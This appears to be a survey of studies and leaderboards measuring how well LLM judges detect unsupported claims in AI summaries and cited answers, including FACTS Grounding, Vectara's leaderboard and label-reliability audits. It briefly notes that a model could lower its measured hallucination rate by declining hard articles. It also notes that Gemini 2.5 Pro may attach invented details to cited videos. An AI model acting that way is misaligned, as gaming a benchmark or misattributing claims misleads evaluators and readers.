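Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether long responses stick to a given document. Its judges count a whole response as ungrounded if it contains even one unsupported claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses and published their accuracy rates. These rates imply that people considered 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges performed as follows.

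| | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1% | 61.8% |
| Passing everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1% |

Cheng and colleagues chose the first two as the benchmark's judges. GPT-5's accuracy was 71.6%, lower than the 78.8% a judge would get by calling every response grounded. GPT-5 is still of some use, because it caught two thirds of the errors and such a judge would catch none. But people agreed with only 46 (40%) of its 115 flags.

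A smaller share of flags would be right where errors are rarer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are ungrounded and that GPT-5 makes mistakes at the same rates. It would catch 50 × 46/68, or about 34, of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flag 950 × 69/252, or about 260, of the others. Only 34 of its 294 flags, about 12%, would be right. A person who reviewed every flag would read almost nine responses for each error found, and 16 errors would remain among the 706 responses that passed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 13% of flags would be right. The checkers' error rates could differ in practice, for instance if a stronger model's responses were easier to check.

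With a slightly reworded prompt, GPT-5 caught more than twice as many errors but raised almost four times as many false alarms. The new wording apparently changed how strict GPT-5 was more than how well it told good responses from bad ones. Somebody has to decide how strict a judge should be, and Cheng and colleagues did so by choosing the combinations of model and prompt with the best macro F1 against the human labels. They needed those labels even though no person takes part when the benchmark runs.

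OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since this test, and newer models may catch more errors with fewer false alarms. None of the summary-checking tests described here includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the judge knows the right answer

In some recent tests, judges agreed with people much more closely. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about documents averaging 51 pages and used judges to mark the answers. Five judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus, matched human verdicts on 96.0% to 97.3% of 150 answers, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.95.

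Thirteen annotators had already found the evidence in the documents and written the correct answers, which averaged about five tokens. These judges therefore didn't have to read the documents and only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing. Judges agreed with people less often when the comparison was harder. They matched people on 91% to 95% of cases when deciding whether a model's response stated the facts that annotators had extracted from a page, and on 77% to 90% when deciding whether a model had pointed to the right part of a page. People also agreed with one another less on these two tasks, so some of the drop reflects unclear cases.

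An accuracy of 97% in marking answers therefore does not show that judges can check summaries. The judge in FACTS Grounding has to do the difficult part itself, which people did in DocScope by providing the known answers. The newer models also make the comparison imperfect, but even the cheapest judge reached 96% on DocScope's easiest task, so having a known answer probably matters more than which model is the judge.

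### Long sources

A checker is more likely to miss something in a long source because it has more text to search. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) found that most checkers matched human annotations best when they received one summary sentence and only the relevant parts of the hospital record. This approach depends on finding those parts first.

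Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared ways of handling long input on eight datasets with human labels. The sources included news collections, scientific articles and government reports, mostly thousands of words long. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 64.1% when given the full source. A second method checked each summary sentence against one document or section at a time and kept the highest score, much as SummaC does with sentences. Both GPT-4o and the larger MiniCheck model scored 63.3% with this method. MiniCheck scored 59.6% when it cut the source into fixed-length pieces, regardless of document and section boundaries.

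They also tested whether document order affected GPT-4o's verdicts by moving the documents most similar to the summary to the beginning, middle or end of the input. For a collection of news articles in random order, where the order should make no difference, balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when these documents came first. This was the largest change, but it is based on only 90 summaries, so a few verdicts could account for much of it. Across five datasets, accuracy changed by 3 to 4 points on average, and slightly more when the most similar documents were in the middle. Similarly, the models that wrote summaries were often less faithful to documents in the middle.

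Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately, so that their order cannot affect the result. But a checker that sees one document at a time will miss support spread over two. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the distance between pieces of evidence matters more than their position, at least for models answering questions. In DocScope, accuracy fell as the evidence lay further apart, but showed no clear relation to whether it came early or late in the document. They tested newer models than GPT-4o on a different task, so their results do not show that current judges are free of position effects.

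### Additions that are true but unsupported

A judge model's knowledge of the world can interfere when it should rely only on the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, FHSumBench, in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They began with summaries that people had labelled correct and had a program add a short description to a name. One summary said a woman charged with murder was in custody at a hospital in Belfast. The program described Belfast as either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the source, or "a city in America", which is false. About a third of the 1,336 summaries contain a true addition, a third a false one, and the rest none.

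The judge had to sort the summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing, and prompting it to reason step by step made almost no difference. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors with step-by-step reasoning. In 19 of them, it reported no hallucination because it relied on information from its training or treated the addition as if it came from the source. In nine, it labelled the addition false for lack of evidence.

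The best remedy the researchers tried was to make the judge look for evidence in the source before consulting outside knowledge. This corrected 11 of the 19 errors, but GPT-4o's overall score rose only to 0.50. A larger model was not always better, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not clearly improve on the 32-billion-parameter version. Because a program planted the errors, the researchers knew the right labels without new annotators. But these additions all have the same grammatical form, so the scores may not carry over to additions that models make on their own.

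FaithBench contains additions of that kind, and judges tend to accept them too. Even when given annotated examples, o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign. One benign summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although its source never explicitly did. Another source gave the number of confirmed "cases" in China and elsewhere in February 2020, and the summary called them cases of "the disease". The annotators labelled that addition unwanted, although most readers would have supplied the same word. A judge that applied one rule to both summaries would disagree with the annotators on one of them.

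## How reliable the human labels are

Researchers normally count a disagreement between a checker and an annotator as the checker's error. Every accuracy figure so far therefore depends partly on how often the annotator is wrong.

### A second look at disputed labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked human labels from 14 datasets that mark whether a document supports a statement. They first had a model discard statements that nobody could verify as written, about 42% of the examples, and dropped some that merely copied the document. After balancing the labels, they had 1,749 examples.

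Careful reading took about four minutes per example, so the researchers used models to find examples whose labels might be wrong. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, gave a verdict and their reasoning on each example. In 40% of the examples, at least one model contradicted the human label. A smaller model then rated the reasoning on completeness, logic and faithfulness, and 344 examples passed all three tests.

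Five of the researchers read these 344, with two people on each, and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they concluded that the dataset's label was wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they concluded that the model had made a mistake. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

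| Outcome | Examples | Share of the 344 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong human label | 117 | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% |

The wrong and ambiguous labels together make up 16% of the 1,749 examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, because they changed the mix of examples by filtering and balancing them. The true share could also be higher, since nobody rechecked the labels that matched all four models' answers.

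In the first round, the two readers of each example worked separately and agreed only 52.4% of the time. The examples were the most difficult cases, so this rate is not typical of annotation in general. The readers went back over 171 examples to rule out careless mistakes before settling the final counts. Still, the claim that 117 labels are wrong depends on readers who often disagreed at first.

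The procedure also favours models. Only labels that differed from a model's verdict could be corrected, so every correction moved the data towards a model's verdict. Before deciding, the readers saw the model's reasoning, which had already been filtered for being convincing. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT, but not to trust it fully. SAFE raised similar doubts because its developers themselves decided who was right when it disagreed with annotators. A fairer test would hide the models' reasoning and include examples where every model agreed with the label, to measure how often a second reader overturns those labels too.

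Most of the disputed labels had been too strict. The number of statements labelled "unsupported" fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled "supported" rose slightly, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous statements. In the 68 model errors, the model was often too lenient, and in nearly half of them it overlooked a detail. For example, GPT-4o accepted that the racing manager Colin Kolles was his father's youngest son, although the document did not mention his place in the family.

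### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous examples by their main cause.

| Kind | Share | The document | The statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual | 37.7% | Calls a photographer only "Richardson" | Calls him Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | Quotes a bookmaker calling its offensive tweet a joke and adding that it meant no offence | The bookmaker apologised |
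| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists a phonetic symbol among the consonants of the Araona language | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Puts the average American man's weight at 197.9 pounds | It is around 198 pounds |

The other 2.5% fitted none of these. Some of the examples are more doubtful than others. Most readers would accept "around 198" for 197.9, and a rule on rounding would settle it. But two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether "it was a joke" is an apology, and no similar rule will resolve that.

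### Changes in the rankings

The researchers then scored nine checkers before and after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples. They left out the four models that had picked the disputed cases. The table gives macro F1 for six of the nine, with each checker's rank in brackets.

| Checker | Original labels | After cleaning | Ambiguous examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
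| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B, trained the same way | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. On the ambiguous examples, the small Llama model beat o1, which Seo and colleagues attribute to datasets treating ambiguous cases differently. The way the examples were selected probably explains more, because an example could enter the ambiguous set only if a large model had contradicted its label, and o1 is likely to contradict the same labels as related models. A macro F1 of 9.4 is far worse than random guessing, which is hard to explain in any other way. MiniCheck contradicted these labels less often,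 so it gained least from their removal. The results show that faulty labels can change the ranking of checkers with similar scores, but they are weaker evidence that o1 is better than MiniCheck.

Adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped almost every model and raised o1 to 88.7, the highest score in the study. Unlike FaithJudge's examples, these came from other data, so they could not reveal the answers.

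### One label for two questions

Accurate human labels can still be the wrong standard for a checker if the two use different criteria. Many tests of hallucination detection use quiz questions with short reference answers, and a program or a judge model compares a model's answer with the reference. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra". A model answers that it is Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927. A judge that looks for false statements will pass this answer, but one that rejects any claim that isn't in the reference will call it a hallucination.

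*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three small open models answered 300 questions each, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and looking elsewhere when necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven judge models then labelled the answers under two prompts, one asking whether the reference supported everything in the answer and the other whether the answer was factually correct. For four of the judges, the table gives the range of each judge's kappa with the first annotator across the three sets of answers.

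| Judge | Asked about support | Asked about correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

The annotator accepted 147 of the 300 answers by Mistral 7B. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when asked about support, and 40 when asked about correctness. Further tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the difference came from the question, not the length or structure of the prompt. Removing the extra material from answers also cut the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

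GPT-5.4 followed the first prompt, and its strictness could have been right for checking a summary. Claude seems to have treated the same prompt as a question about truth. A researcher who used that prompt to label a test of factual correctness would get almost useless labels from GPT-5.4 and good ones from Claude, though both are leading models, and could not tell which labels were good without human labels to compare them with.

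With the second prompt, both models reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.78 on two of the three sets of answers. That is close to the agreement between the two people (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). The models did worse on Mistral's answers, which were longer. The study covers only short English questions and treats one person's labels as correct.

The same confusion may affect older results. Valjakka and colleagues point out that in the short-answer tests of semantic entropy, GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. It may therefore have marked correct answers with extra details as errors. Other studies labelled answers by how many words they shared with the reference. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, that method reached a kappa of at most 0.48, even with its best cut-off, and most of its errors were wrong answers labelled as correct.

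### Statements that need outside knowledge

Summaries raise a related problem, because a reader may need background knowledge to see that the source supports a sentence. One news story reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows from following golf that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will find the summary faithful, but one who doesn't know this will find nothing in the story about winning the Masters.

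*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives such sentences their own label, Out-Dependent, for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a web page containing the missing knowledge. Another label, Ambiguous, covers sentences whose verdict depends on how one reads them. One summary described a chemical plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007, but the sentence could also mean that the plant moved that year.

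The resulting dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The annotators found that the source supported 74% of the sentences and that about 15% were fabricated or contradicted it. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

A model's error rate depends heavily on how these intermediate cases are counted. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate is about 6% if all the intermediate cases count as acceptable and 22% if none do. With only two labels, each annotator has to make that choice, and their decision may depend on what they already know. The extra label leaves the choice to whoever uses the data. A news site might accept the Masters wins, while a law firm might want to see every sentence that needs outside knowledge.

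Ding and colleagues also found such cases among FaithBench's existing labels. A passage about the Booker Prize said only that it was the prize's 46th year, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators had all considered this consistent, but Ding and colleagues labelled it Out-Dependent.

Applying the new label still takes judgement. Its definition treats knowledge of the language as part of the document, so someone must decide whether "green jacket" is golf vocabulary or golf knowledge. Annotators also still make ordinary mistakes. Two graduate students with publications in the field annotated VeriGray after training and a quiz, and they reviewed many labels again whenever any of five models disagreed. Even so, a reader corrected dozens of annotation errors, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

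Judge models rarely flagged when they were using outside knowledge. All the models tested missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually labelling them supported. GPT-5 was among them, but it had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on the clearly faithful and unfaithful sentences. Letting it search the web pages that the annotators had saved, which are a form of curated evidence, raised this only to 83.6%.

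### Whole summaries and single sentences

Most datasets have one human label per summary. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* examines whether annotators follow that rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a lowest score of 0 and an average of 0.67. The strict rule corresponds to the lowest score. The researchers had five open models judge every sentence in four datasets, then correlated each summary's human label with its lowest and average scores. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five.

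| Dataset | Lowest score | Average score | Judges for which the average correlated better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one wrong verdict can change the lowest score completely but barely moves the average. A judge that is wrong on a random 10% of sentences will pass all eight sentences of a faithful summary only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The researchers calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before the comparison became unreliable, and found that all five judges made fewer. Their calculation assumes that the sentences of a summary are right or wrong independently.

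The two datasets with the clearest results, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, are also the least suitable. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. If so, its labels are not evidence about people. In AggreFact-Other, the annotator who checked the judges found 54% of the sampled sentences unclear or fragmentary, often because software had split the text badly. Results from the other two datasets are mixed. A simulation in the paper shows that the gap between the correlations can be small even when the tendency to average is strong, but this means only that the small gaps don't rule out such a tendency.

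More direct evidence came from rechecking summaries that were labelled faithful even though all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked the sentences that all five had rejected and confirmed 10 of 13 suspected errors in AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm. Such summaries made up only 2% of those labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 7% in DiverSumm, but this count excludes errors that even one judge missed.

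Annotators can also miss an error within a sentence. In one dataset of meeting summaries, a sentence labelled faithful cites Resolution 20-0386, but the source has 21-0386. A checker that flagged the error would be scored as incorrect. Ranking checkers by their agreement with such labels therefore gives higher scores to those that miss the same small errors as the annotators.

### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

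Even imperfect human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a few hundred of them and many thousands of machine verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the small human set gives an imprecise estimate and the large machine set gives a biased one. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat the machine verdicts as true or try to correct them with rules of thumb, such as combining several prompts.

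Prediction-powered inference uses both sets. The judge gives a verdict on everything, and the human labels show how far it is off on average:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small set

The 200 invented summaries used earlier to explain scoring can serve as the small set. People found 20 of them unfaithful and the judge flagged 30. Suppose the judge also flags 14% of another 10,000 summaries. Counting an unfaithful summary as 1 and a faithful one as 0, the estimated share of unfaithful summaries is

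0.14 + (20 − 30)/200 = 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09

The judge's flag rate is five percentage points too high, so the method subtracts five points. This removes the bias whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the 200 summaries are a random sample of the same kind of material as the 10,000.

The estimate is not necessarily more precise, however. Its variance is

Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(human verdict − judge's verdict)/n

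where N is 10,000 and n is 200. The first term is tiny, but the second is not, because the judge and the people disagreed on 26 of the 200 summaries. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Using the 200 human labels alone gives an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so here adding 10,000 machine verdicts makes the result worse.

A refined version takes the weighted average of the two estimates that has the lowest variance. In this example, the prediction-powered estimate gets about a third of the weight. The result is about 9.7%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is as precise as an estimate from about 240 human labels alone. The 10,000 machine verdicts therefore add only as much precision as roughly 40 more human labels would, although the judge agrees with people 87% of the time.

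Another approach uses the judge's error rates to estimate u, the true share of unfaithful summaries. This judge flags 60% of unfaithful summaries and 10% of faithful ones, so it should flag 0.60u + 0.10(1 − u) of all summaries. Setting this equal to the observed share, 0.14, gives u = 0.08. This method assumes the judge's error rates are the same on the large set as on the small one.

### How much labelling a judge can save

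Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the small gain in this example is no accident. They consider yes-or-no verdicts on a random sample and ask how many human labels a judge can replace. The most that any unbiased method can achieve is to multiply the value of the human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. In the example ρ² is 0.18, so the limit is 1.21, and no number of extra machine verdicts can raise it.

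Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate, meaning that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's outputs. In that case ρ² is at most one half and the limit is 2, so a judge can save at most half of the human labels. The example meets this condition, since the judge is right on 87% of verdicts and 90% of the summaries are faithful. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts contain little information about how many errors the model makes.

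Tests on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot conversations mostly gave gains well below the limit. The gain exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Asking the judge for probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit when the model under test was as good as the judge.

The same formula applies to the judges of FACTS Grounding. GPT-5's error rates on the 320 test responses give a ρ² of about 0.12, so 100 human labels combined with any number of GPT-5's verdicts would be equivalent to at most 113 human labels alone.

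Better judges save many more human labels. Suppose a judge disagreed with people on only 4 of the 200 summaries, missing two unfaithful ones and wrongly flagging two others. Then ρ² would be 0.79, and each human label would be worth almost five labels used without the judge. In general, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit is 2/ε. Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends only on the ratio of their error rates. Spotting an unsupported sentence may be easier than not writing one. If so, a judge can exceed the limit of 2 even when it evaluates the newest models.

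Without correction, a judge can also put models in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time could overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so the order is certain only if the two models differ by more than 20 points. In an extreme case, the ranking reverses completely. This happens when models answer yes-or-no questions and each gets right everything the judge gets right and more, because a better model then disagrees with the judge more often and the judge ranks it lower.

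Researchers can also need fewer human labels if they choose which items people see. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. Other models first score all the items. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them over the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same precision. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the method should work less well where people disagree with the judge for reasons that the other models don't share. The usual forms of prediction-powered inference assume that the choice of items does not depend on earlier human answers, though *Prediction-Powered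 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites newer versions that relax this assumption.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model under evaluation, because the workers' labels also need correcting against better ones. If the annotators in the example had missed one unfaithful summary in five, the true number would be 25, not the 20 they found. The corrected estimate would include that mistake, and its standard error would not reflect it.

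## How often AI summaries and cited answers contain errors

Two public leaderboards track how often language models add information that isn't in a document they were told to use as their only source. Both use automated judges to count these cases, so the published rates depend on the judge as well as the models.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, the company behind the HHEM checker, has ranked models by the hallucinations in their summaries since 2023. By late 2025 the leading models' scores had bunched together, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with 7,731 new ones. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and their subjects include law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are easy reading, such as a first-person piece on panic attacks. The others are harder, such as a chip manual explaining which pins set a device's boot order. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers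 to train a model on them.

Each model must summarise an article in no more than a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations.

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the model summarised

This calculation excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Refusing hard articles could therefore lower a model's error rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Its chart of the 25 best models at the relaunch included only those that had summarised at least 95%.

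Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for difficult articles and tended to rise with length. These figures are from the end of 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Some of the most capable models did worse than a cheap one, possibly because of the ban on inference. A model that reasons at length may connect two facts in an article and state the result, which many readers would accept but is against the prompt's rules. The length of the summaries may also matter, because HHEM gives one verdict on the whole text. If two models each get 1% of their sentences wrong, and the errors are independent, the one that writes 5 sentences per summary will have an error in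 about 5% of its summaries (1 − 0.99⁵), while the one that writes 15 will have an error in about 14%. Vectara lists the average length of each model's summaries but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it.

Chance has little effect on rates based on so many articles. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for Flash-Lite and 0.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Mistakes by HHEM matter more. The leaderboard uses the commercial version, while the open version had a balanced accuracy of only about two thirds in tests by Tamber and colleagues. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than that. This does not limit how many errors HHEM missed, and false alarms could be more common for models that write differently. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so an independent human count of errors in a random sample of these summaries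 would be especially useful.

### FACTS Grounding scores

A response passes Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark if it answers the request comprehensively and takes everything it states from the given document (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Google chose models from different companies in case a judge gave higher scores to responses from its own model family.

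Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (Cheng et al., December 2025) introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding and combined it with three other tests. One asks trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, another lets the model search the web, and the third uses images. Part of each test is private, and the scores average the public and private parts. The paper gives these results for the four models with the highest overall scores.

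| Model | Grounding | From memory | With search | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 53.6% |

A model can evidently get better at answering from memory or with search without getting better at grounding, which means basing its answers on a given document. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor from memory and with search, but about five points worse at grounding. The 95% confidence intervals for grounding are about two points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 came fifth overall despite a grounding score of only 36.2%.

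About 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses failed FACTS Grounding, compared with 13.6% on the other leaderboard. The two rates measure different things, because a response can fail FACTS Grounding for not properly answering the request, even if it contains no unsupported claim. The benchmark's judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also flag more responses than people do.

These two judges come from the same companies as the three leading models, which could raise those models' scores. However, o3 scored poorly despite sharing a developer with one of the judges.

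### One set of summaries, two error rates

The measured rate of errors in AI summaries can depend heavily on which model judges them. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 110 million parameters to summarise Bengali articles, then had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations, while Claude found them in 25.5% of the summaries.

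In a blind test, five of the paper's authors checked 100 summaries on which the judges agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. In the disputed cases, the five sided with Claude 84% of the time and with GPT-5.2 38% of the time. The figures total more than 100%, so they must sometimes have sided with both judges.

Claude's hallucination labels matched the annotators' on 82% of the summaries they checked, and GPT-5.2's matched on 41%. GPT-5.2 had labelled every summary free of hallucinations, so the annotators must have found hallucinations in the other 59%. That isn't an estimate for all 1,000 summaries, because the annotators saw a disproportionate number of disputed ones, but it does rule out a true rate of zero. Claude's hallucination rate of 25.5% is more believable, though confirming it would take a random sample.

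Sumit and colleagues also report the average of the two rates, 12.8%. Averaging helps when judges err in opposite directions by similar amounts. Here one judge missed every hallucination the annotators found, so including it could only lower the estimate.

Researchers also cannot solve the problem by choosing a model that was strict in another audit. GPT-5.2, the lenient judge here, was the strictest of three judges in an audit of answers that cite videos.

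### Answers that cite videos

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) examined whether the videos cited by an AI search system support its claims. They put 1,000 medical, 1,000 general and 109 economic questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it for claims backed by YouTube videos. After they dropped very short claims and those with more than one source, 11,943 claims remained, each citing a single video.

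A speech recognition program transcribed the videos. Three judge models then received each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. If a judge found a claim unsupported, it also had to choose a reason: the claim contradicted the video, overstated what it shows, contained a detail that appears nowhere in the text ("unverifiable"), or fell into one of a few rarer categories.

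The table gives the share of claims that each judge found unsupported. The rows that exclude overstated claims, and two of the economic totals, are calculated from the published shares of each kind of error.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
| The same, without overstated claims | 5.6% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Economic questions | 5.5% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
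| The same, without overstated claims | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.2 counted two to three times as many errors as the other judges, but overstated claims account for almost all of the gap. The judges found similar totals for contradictions and invented details, but applied different thresholds for when an exaggerated claim counts as unsupported by its source. On medical questions, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok flagged under 4% of the claims, and two thirds of the errors that GPT-5.2 found were overstatements.

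Two people checked about 200 of the claims, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had flagged. They both labelled the first 49 and agreed on 88%. The judges matched the first annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and the second on 90% to 95%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, probably because it was stricter about exaggeration, but it agreed with the second annotator on 94%. Human labels alone would therefore not settle how strict a judge should be, because the answer depends on who supplies the labels.

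The second annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini 3 Flash had passed, but this sample is too small to rule out many missed errors. If 6% of passed claims were unsupported, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Since Gemini passed roughly 95% of all the claims, those unsupported claims would roughly double its count of errors.

Other limitations of the audit would make the rates too high. A judge that reads only text will reject a claim if the supporting figure appears only on a chart in the video. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash direct access to the videos for a sample of about 1,000 claims, half of them previously judged unsupported. It found support for about 125 of the previously unsupported claims, roughly a quarter. Most of the rest still had no support.

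With the other measured features held equal, a claim's odds of being unsupported were between 5 and 21 times higher if none of its noun phrases appeared in the video's text than if all of them did. Longer claims were also more likely to be unsupported. Both patterns are consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro adding details learned in training and then citing the video for them, but they do not prove it. An added date or percentage makes a claim look better researched, and readers have to search through the video to check it.

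### Rates per claim and per answer

When 6% of claims are unsupported, a much larger share of answers can contain an unsupported claim. The general questions produced about four claims each in the final data. If errors were independent, 22% (1 − 0.94⁴) of four-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim at Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 6%, and 56% would at GPT-5.2's rate. These shares would be lower if errors clustered in a few answers.

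Converting error rates per sentence into rates per summary also helps when comparing human and machine counts. Annotators for VeriGray, the dataset with a separate label for sentences that need outside knowledge, found about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful. The dataset's summaries average five sentences, so if errors were independent, about 27% of summaries of that length would contain at least one unfaithful sentence. HHEM flagged more than 10% of GPT-5's summaries on Vectara's articles. That rate counts summaries rather than sentences, so the lower human figure does not mean that people were more lenient than the machine. The two rates also come from different texts, so one cannot be substituted for the other.

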